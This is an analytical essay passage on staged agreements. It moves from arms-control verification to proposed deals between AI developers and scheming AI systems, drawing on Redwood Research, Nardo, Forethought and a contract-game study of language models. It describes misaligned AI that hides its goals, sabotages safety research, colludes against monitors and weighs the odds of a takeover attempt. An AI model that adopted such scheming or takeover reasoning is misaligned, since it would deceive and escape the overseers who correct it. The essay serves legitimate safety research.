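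| Years from now | Gain from cheating | Expected loss, if verification work starts now | Expected loss, if it starts in two years | Gain from cheating, if a limit after one year slows its growth to 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 25 | 31 |
| 4 | 160 | 80 | 50 | 39 |

With no limit in place yet, a limit would hold in the first and second years. By the third year, cheating is worthwhile again even though verification has improved. If the parties wait two years to build trust before starting work on verification, a limit would never hold. If they start now and agree on a limit after one year, the limit slows the growth in what a party could gain by cheating, and it holds in every later year shown.

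These numbers are invented, and real parties would not know when their window opened, but the example shows that the two positions are compatible. Small stages help if they improve verification faster than the gain from cheating grows. A stage in which the parties only exchange friendly statements uses up time. Governments should therefore begin research on verification before they trust each other, as Scher and colleagues propose for Stage One. A modest early limit that inspectors can already check may also be worth more than a strict later one.

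The value of future cooperation might also grow. If stronger systems make an uncontrolled race more dangerous, each side loses more when the agreement ends, and if that loss doubled every year, it would keep up with the gain from breaking the agreement. But a government that doubts the danger will not count this loss, so it will be less willing to join an agreement and more likely to break one.

Cooperation is hardest to sustain if one side expects superintelligence to give it permanent power over the others. Threatening to end the agreement would not deter that side, because it would no longer need the others' cooperation. Scher and colleagues propose deterring it with the threat of sabotage and force, which works only if the others notice cheating in time and are willing to act. They also hope to persuade governments that nobody would win a race to superintelligence, because an uncontrollable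 superintelligence would threaten even the side that built it. A government that believed this would expect to gain little from cheating, even in the last stage.

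## Staged deals between a developer and an AI system

A developer could also make an agreement with an AI system it has built. If the system is misaligned, it may hide this and wait for a chance to pursue its own goals. Researchers call such a system a schemer. The developer would offer the system something it values, such as computing time or money for a cause, in return for honest disclosure or safe work.

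The system does not have to be conscious for a deal to work. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says a system only has to act as though it can make deals. If an offer changes what the system does, the developer has a reason to consider making one.

### Why an early schemer might accept

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* begins with a hypothetical AI system from March 2028 that has automated software engineering. The system is misaligned but too weak to seize power, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research. That December, the developer deploys a more capable successor, which is also misaligned and eventually takes over. The developer never learns that the first system was misaligned. If it had made a deal with the first system to get that information, it might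 not have deployed the second.

The proposal is for systems like the first one, which have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system can expect its developer to replace it soon. To keep any influence, it needs a successor that gains power and serves its goals. The successor might share those goals, but probably not if each system cares mainly about itself. It might reward the earlier system for its help, but the two cannot negotiate in advance. The earlier system could also try to train its successor to obey it. However, it would have to do so secretly, and its developer has already failed at a similar task under easier conditions.

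The developer, by contrast, already exists and can make an offer. In return, the system could show how it hides its reasoning, stop its sabotage, report security flaws, or reveal the signals its copies use to cooperate against their monitors. A system likely to succeed in taking over would probably refuse, because no developer could offer it enough.

### Why the promise is hard to believe

Redwood Research borrows from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational opponents fight wars that harm both sides. He gave three reasons: they hide information, they disagree over something they cannot divide, or they cannot trust each other's promises. Redwood thinks truly indivisible issues are rare. Hidden information is partly a problem of promises too, because an AI system could speak more freely if it trusted the developer not to use what it said against it. This makes credible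 commitment the main obstacle to a deal.

An AI system has unusually good reasons to doubt a promise from its developer. It is not a legal person, so it cannot sue. The developer controls much of what it sees and remembers, and regularly tests it with invented situations. The developer can offer more to make up for this doubt, but a very generous offer may be hard to believe.

Suppose a system expects to gain 10 units of value by staying hidden and would lose all of it by disclosing its misalignment. The developer promises 100 units in ten years in return for disclosure, which is worthwhile if the chance of payment is above 10%. The system's best estimate is 30%, but at these stakes it considers every chance from 5% to 60%, so the expected result ranges from a loss of 5 to a gain of 50. Under unanimity, it has no preference and stays hidden. If the developer offers a deal a hundredth of the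 size, and the system considers only chances from 20% to 40% at those stakes, it accepts.

This application of stake-dependent confidence is an inference, not part of Redwood's proposal, and AI systems may not behave this way. A system could also refuse a large deal because it cannot take back information it has disclosed, and the developer could then retrain it and refuse to pay. A small deal with immediate payment reduces both that risk and the stakes, so a system that accepted it would not show why it had refused the large one. To find out, a developer could offer deals of different sizes with the same delay before payment.

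Disclosure is also hard to divide into stages. When a system provides the first solid evidence that it is misaligned, it reveals most of what it has to hide, just as Belmont's control centre used up most of its money in the first stage. The early stages should therefore be exchanges that an aligned system would also accept, so that accepting them reveals little about whether the system is misaligned.

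### A possible sequence

The exchanges in the table come from Redwood Research's proposal and its later essay, *Being honest with AIs*. Their order, and the condition that each starts only after the one before it, are inferences.

| Stage | The system's part | The developer's part | What the system cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: free choice | Chooses how to use a small gift | Gives computing time or money and asks for nothing | A hint of what it values |
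| Two: checkable work | Does its best on a task with a clear result | Pays when the result is in | Evidence of its abilities |
| Three: limited disclosure | Reports a security flaw | Pays when engineers confirm the flaw | A flaw it might have used |
| Four: full disclosure | Gives evidence of its misalignment | Pays part immediately and puts the rest in trust | Its secrecy, and perhaps its continued use |
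| Five: long service | Does honest safety work | The trust pays after a later investigation | The work, and any chance to gain power that it gave up |

The original proposal stages the payment to some extent. The system could spend part of its money once the developer had partly confirmed that the system was keeping the deal, while most of the money would stay invested until a fuller investigation was possible.

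By Stage Four, the developer has made three small payments, which are weak evidence that it will make a much larger one. The developer also needs something to lose, such as the chance to make deals with later systems. If it expects those deals to be worth $20 million, and there is a 10% chance that later systems would learn of a broken promise and refuse to deal, it has a reason to keep promises of up to $2 million. To make larger promises believable, the developer has to make broken promises harder to hide.

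### Paying now, paying through others, and telling the truth

A deal that both sides can complete and check within days avoids the long wait for payment. Redwood Research favours immediate payment when a system can immediately show better behaviour, partly because this builds a record of kept promises. Immediate payment is much less useful for securing years of honest research or a promise not to seize power, because the developer cannot check either at the time of payment.

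Transformer describes an early trial of such a deal by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They offered the model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks openly instead of deceiving the experimenters, along with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they donated the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering it the chance to take its objections to Fish. The trial is therefore evidence that a model may respond to an offer, but not that payment was the reason.

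For longer deals, Redwood suggests a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. The developer would donate money to the foundation, and the trustees and the system would decide how to spend it, within the law and without endangering people. The system would then mainly have to trust the foundation instead of the developer. The foundation would also preserve the system and its records, so that investigators with better tools could judge years later whether the system had kept the deal. This arrangement would not appeal to a system that wanted its payment immediately.

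In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests using individuals instead. The developer signs contracts with several people whom the system trusts, preferably in different countries. Each agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay that person if the system behaves well and would spend the money acceptably. The person promises to spend the money as the system asks. A court could make the developer pay, but the system must then rely on the person's honesty. A commenter suggested putting the money in escrow, which would remove the temptation to keep it but require the developer to provide it upfront.

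Neither arrangement helps if the system thinks the foundation or the contract is fictional. Redwood's essay on honesty addresses this with three policies, which a developer could combine:

- The developer never lies to a system about deals, and never stages fake offers that resemble real ones.
- It chooses a phrase that it will use only in truthful messages, and stops ordinary users from entering it.
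- It compensates a system that helps people at its own expense, especially if someone deceived it.

These policies would restrict some useful experiments. Developers learn how systems behave by putting them in invented situations, and fake deals would be among the most informative. But each fake offer makes real offers less believable. The system in the earlier example needs a chance of payment above 10%. If it cannot tell real offers from fake ones, the developer must make fewer than nine fake offers for every real one, even if it honors every real one.

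The essay applies its standard to past experiments and criticises one in the *Sleeper agents* study, because the model faced something much like a real deal and the experimenters did not follow through when the model confessed. It praises Greenblatt and Fish for keeping their main promises, but notes that their instructions contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models.

A developer should adopt an honesty policy before trying the other remedies, because a system that doubts that an offer is real has no reason to trust that it will be paid. Small deals with immediate payment can then build a track record. A foundation is worth its extra cost mainly for the large payments that come later.

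### What the system can know and remember

Even an honest developer may fail to convince a system. Commenters on Nardo's post pointed out that a developer could fake the contract and the evidence for it. Nardo replied that this is harder if the system can browse the internet and hold video calls, because the developer would have to simulate much more. But a system with that much freedom is harder for people to monitor.

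Any staged deal has a memory problem because the system, by default, forgets each negotiation when it ends, while the developer keeps the record. The developer can put a summary in the system's later instructions or train it on documents about the deal, and Redwood thinks training is probably the best option. But the summary and the documents both come from the developer, which benefits from appearing reliable. So the system may learn little about the developer from the stages, even as the developer learns a lot about it.

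An AI system that remembers nothing could still accept a series of small deals if it judged each one alone, as Belmont's directors did, but it could not keep track of what it had disclosed. The developer could ask a thousand copies for one harmless detail each and combine the answers into a disclosure that no copy would have agreed to on those terms. Belmont faced the same danger with its shipping records, but its directors could look up what they had already sold. A fair developer would have to show each copy the whole schedule and everything other copies had disclosed.

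A deal with one copy of an AI system may not bind the other copies, especially if the system pursues different goals in different conversations. Its successor may have different goals too. That gives an early schemer a reason to deal with people instead of waiting for its successor, but it also means the developer cannot rely on one system's good record when it deploys the next. The developer has to start again at low stakes with each new system, although a successor could consider the developer's record.

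The system may also behave well only while little is at stake, as some inspected partners do. Redwood hopes that an unpaid balance will keep the system loyal, because it would collect the balance only if people remain in control. But if, for example, the balance is worth 5 units, a successful takeover is worth 1,000, and any attempt forfeits the balance, the system gains by trying once its chance of success is above 0.5%. A balance large enough to deter an early system may therefore be too small to deter a more capable one.

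Transformer warns that paying an AI system $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its scheming could lead it to scheme so that it has evidence to sell. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, adds that confessing may leave the system worse off even if the developer pays, because the developer is likely to modify it or stop using it. He wants AI systems to have some legal rights, including rights to own property and make contracts, so that they gain more from cooperating than a reward for turning themselves in.

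In a comment on Nardo's post, Stephen Fowler objects to the whole approach. Fowler argues that if people can be safe only by bribing an AI system, something has already gone seriously wrong, and that researchers who feel indebted to a system give it another way to manipulate society. This is a good reason to prevent individual researchers from making their own deals, but a weaker objection to a small payment that outsiders approve and that the system cannot use to gain power.

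### Contracts between language models

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, published in July 2026, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested what language models do when they can make binding contracts with each other. The models played a game in which two players, Red and Blue, had to cross a board of 16 squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square they entered. Each player started with 14 chips of its own colour and two green ones. A player that reached the goal earned 20 points plus five for each chip it had left, and a player that did not earned nothing.

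On 20 boards, both players could finish alone. On another 20, each needed two of the other's chips, and on the remaining 40, only Blue needed help. The players could promise to supply chips for some of each other's moves, but could break those promises. In some versions they could first negotiate a binding contract for up to eight turns. One kind of contract was computer code that listed the squares for which each player would supply chips, and the game carried it out automatically. Another covered the same kind of exchange in ordinary language, and a separate AI model judged whether it applied to each move. The third kind transferred points between players who reached the goal.

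The researchers tested six models from four providers, each playing against a copy of itself under instructions to be selfish. The table gives averages across all the models and boards.

| Contract | Share of the highest possible joint score | Games in which both players finished | Ordinary promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Squares, in code | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | 75% | 57% | 33% |
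| Points | 78% | 62% | 30% |

Only the coded contract for squares clearly helped. The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares, but on boards where both players needed help, both finished 46% of the time with these contracts and 61% without a contract. The contracts usually left out something the players needed, yet the players often treated them as sufficient and made fewer other promises. A developer that negotiates with a system in ordinary language might face a similar problem if either side assumes the deal covers more than it does.

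Enforcement helped most when one player was unreliable. GPT-4.1 and the smaller model Qwen-3-30B played on boards where each needed the other. When Qwen moved first and there was no contract, it kept only 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points and Qwen 51.5. The coded contract raised GPT-4.1's average to 48.5 and also helped Qwen, the player that had been breaking its promises, whose average rose to 65.2.

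These results do not show that a developer and an AI system could make such a deal. The game enforced the contracts, and a player scored zero if it could not supply a chip it owed under a coded contract for squares. An AI system dealing with its developer has no comparable protection, a problem the foundation and the honesty policies are meant to solve. No humans played, and none of the models had a hidden goal to disclose. Each game was a single encounter, so the experiments did not test whether small early deals build trust. Wyse and colleagues suggest that later work include repeated games and games between people and AI systems.

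A closer test would use models that researchers have trained to hide their abilities, as Redwood suggests. Researchers could offer some models a single large payment for revealing what they can do, and offer others a series of smaller payments. They could also vary whether the models remember earlier payments. The researchers would have to pay what they promised.

### Agreeing before the uncertainty is gone

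Going slowly has another drawback, which Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains. Some deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain. A homeowner, for example, can insure a house against lightning only before it is struck. Governments and individuals may miss such deals if they put off lasting agreements about a world with very advanced AI until they understand it better, as many people think they should.

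In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of becoming dominant. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would control one. If each doubling of resources is worth the same to them, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather agree to take 5,000 each. A side whose chance of winning rises above about 92% will no longer accept an equal split.

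Forethought writes about states and individuals, but the argument may also apply to a scheming AI system. Suppose a test next month has an even chance of exposing a misaligned system. The system expects to keep 100 units if the test misses it and one unit if the test catches it. If it values each doubling equally, it would accept 10 units today to disclose its misalignment. If catching a system that the test would miss is worth 60 to the developer, disclosure today is worth 30, because the test would reveal the misalignment half the time anyway. They can agree on any price between 10 and 30. After the test, a system that was caught has nothing left to disclose, and one that was missed would want at least 100, which is more than the 60 its disclosure would be worth to the developer.

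Small stages can make a deal acceptable, but going through them could use up the time in which the deal is possible. Forethought considers agreements that the parties renegotiate in stages, such as one that covers only the next 20 years. This limits the damage from a mistake, but whoever is stronger when the agreement expires can demand better terms, and both sides may race to become stronger. An AI system and its developer could have the same problem if the system becomes more capable between stages, or the developer gets better at reading its goals.

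The case against early agreements is that people may give away too much before they understand what it is worth. Forethought cites 1990s Russia, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people quickly sold theirs for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A developer that promised an AI system a fixed share of all future resources could make a similar mistake on behalf of everyone else.

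Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, restricting harmful uses, and letting an impartial body cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. The first two limits suit payments to an AI system because the developer can state them in advance. A broad power to cancel would make the developer's promise less credible, since the system would have to trust whoever held that power.

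A developer could instead fix the total payment, the permitted uses and the grounds for withholding money at the start, and divide only the performance of the agreement into stages, much as Arden and Belmont did with their walls. The system would have the terms before it disclosed anything, and the developer would never owe more than it had put in trust.
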